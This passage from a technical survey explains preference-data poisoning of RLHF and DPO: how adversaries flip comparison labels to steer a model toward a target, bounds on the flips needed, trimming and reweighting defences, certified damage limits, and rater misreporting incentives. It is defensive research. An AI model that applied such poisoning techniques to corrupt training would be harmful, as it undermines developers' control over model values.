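The first part is the harm from deleting honest data, and the second is the harm from flips that survive. If K is a fixed share ε of N, neither part shrinks as the dataset grows. When all pairs have the same impact s and ε is 0.2, the bound is 0.65s.

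The same calculation for ordinary DPO gives a bound of only the sum of the K greatest impacts divided by N, which is 0.2s here. The explicit bound for Trim-K is therefore never lower than the bound for ordinary DPO. Trim-K improves on ordinary DPO only if deleting the high-impact pairs does less harm than its bound allows, and the developer can't verify this exactly without clean labels.

In practice the harm can be much smaller. Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, after flipping 30% of the labels. The table shows the distance (KL divergence) from the model that clean labels would have produced, so lower is better.

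| Labels flipped | No trimming | Trim-K | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the greatest impact | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Those that move the model towards a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The soft version reduces the weight of high-impact pairs instead of deleting them. The first row shows the attack that Trim-K is designed to stop. In the second row, all three methods also have a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and trimming reduces the distance by only 9%. With smaller attacks, deleting data sometimes did more harm than the false labels. The developer must also supply an upper limit on K. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, honest labels are wasted.

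#### How many flips an attacker needs

A theorem can also guarantee that a small attack will fail. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must flip to steer DPO to a particular target model. The bound is proportional to how strongly the clean comparisons, added together, pull the model away from the target. This pull usually grows with the number of comparisons, so a fixed number of false labels becomes less effective as honest data accumulates. If false labels are instead a fixed share of the data, their number grows along with the pull. The paper also cites an earlier result that an attacker who adds new comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

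#### Learning while the attack continues

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning from comparisons while in use. An adversary sees each true answer and may flip up to C of the T answers. The goal is to do well in the worst cases, such as the worst fifth, rather than on average. False labels are especially harmful here because a few can affect the rare outcomes that matter most.

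The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison that involves features it knows little about, since a false label would have the most influence there. It sets the weight before it sees the answer. If τ is the share of worst cases that count, the total regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\tau}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\tau}$$

apart from logarithms and smaller terms. Here κ is the lowest rate at which the chance of a preference changes with the score gap, and it is at most 1/4 in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Dividing by T gives the regret per comparison. The first term then shrinks as T grows, but the second becomes dε/(κτ) when the adversary flips a fixed share of the answers.

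If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the regret per comparison is at most 2, so the second term is informative only when it is below 2. With constants set to 1, this requires an adversarial share below 5% for two features and the worst fifth of cases. For 4,096 features, the share must be below about one label in 41,000, or one in 8,200 if only average performance matters.

The experiments used two features and 6,000 comparisons. When the algorithm knew how its actions led to outcomes and 20 answers were flipped, its total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 with the weights and about 5,400 to 5,500 without them. A method that ignored the possibility of attack sometimes did better than both, but with 80 flips, still only 1.3% of the answers, its stated range of plausible rewards excluded the true one in every trial.

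#### Certificates for a particular training run

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper bound on the damage an adversary can do for a given learning procedure and dataset. In this setting, each new data point is false with probability ε, and the adversary can adapt its attack as it watches the model change.

The proof assigns a number to every possible state of the model. Suppose that at every step, the damage plus the expected change in this number is at most c, whatever the adversary does. Over a long run the changes average out to zero, so the average damage cannot exceed c. The developer searches for the assignment of numbers that gives the lowest c, and can also tune the learning procedure to lower it.

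Bose and colleagues make this calculation practical for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. On image datasets with 1% to 5% of the data false, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified maximum. They also applied the method to a simple linear reward model trained on HelpSteer ratings and found that badly chosen training settings made it much more vulnerable. They leave deep networks to future work.

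### Why the error remains, and what rater identities add

Without rater identities, no training method can remove the error completely. If a fifth of the raters are adversarial, they can turn a modest honest majority into an even split, and the response that honest raters prefer then cannot be determined by collecting more votes.

Christiano's regret bound and the theorem of Yan and Van Roy avoid this problem because each honest user has a separate history. If the system records which labels are Ana's, false labels from other people cannot permanently outweigh them in its predictions for her. A single shared model has no such reference point unless the organiser has trusted labels.

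Knowing raters' identities also lets the organiser limit which labels an adversary can falsify. In the theory of flipped labels, the adversary can choose the K most influential comparisons in the whole dataset. If the organiser assigns comparisons at random and caps each person's workload, adversarial raters get only about a fifth of the influential ones, and no data has to be deleted. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons have impact 2 and the rest have impact 0.5. The worst-case gradient shift for ordinary DPO is 0.4 if the adversary can flip any fifth of the labels, but only about 0.16 if the flips must come from randomly assigned work.

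An organiser who knows which rater gave each answer can also examine all of a rater's answers together, as the filter in Byzantine Spectral Ranking does, or estimate each rater's reliability, but neither is possible with an anonymous dataset.

### When honest raters have a reason to misreport

When a model must compromise between raters, even those who are not hostile may gain by giving false labels that exaggerate their preferences. Suppose Ana slightly prefers a detailed answer to a short one, by a score gap of 0.5, while two other raters prefer the short one by the same amount. If all three answer according to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the detailed answer gets about 46% of the votes. If Ana instead chooses it every time, its share rises to 59% and the reward model ranks it first.

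To do this, Ana misreports about 38% of her answers. If many people with mild opinions did the same, the share of false labels could exceed a budget based on the number of hostile raters, although exaggerations in opposite directions would partly cancel each other out.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies an exception. If raters' answers contain no randomness and each rater has the same weight on every question, ordinary training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect as choosing a rater at random and following that person's preferences. A rater gains nothing by lying in such a lottery, because the lie matters only if that rater is chosen, and it then produces an outcome the rater likes less.

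Real labelling rarely meets these conditions. People answer close comparisons inconsistently, and when they choose what to label, they can give themselves more weight on the questions they care about. The exception also depends on the model choosing each response in proportion to its support, so it may not hold if the model is trained further towards the highest score.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the Median-of-MLEs, a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that removes most of the incentive to misreport. As its name suggests, it takes a median of separately fitted models, which limits what one person can gain by exaggerating. If the organiser fits one model per rater, the method again requires knowing who gave each label, and it again needs many labels because each rater is fitted separately.
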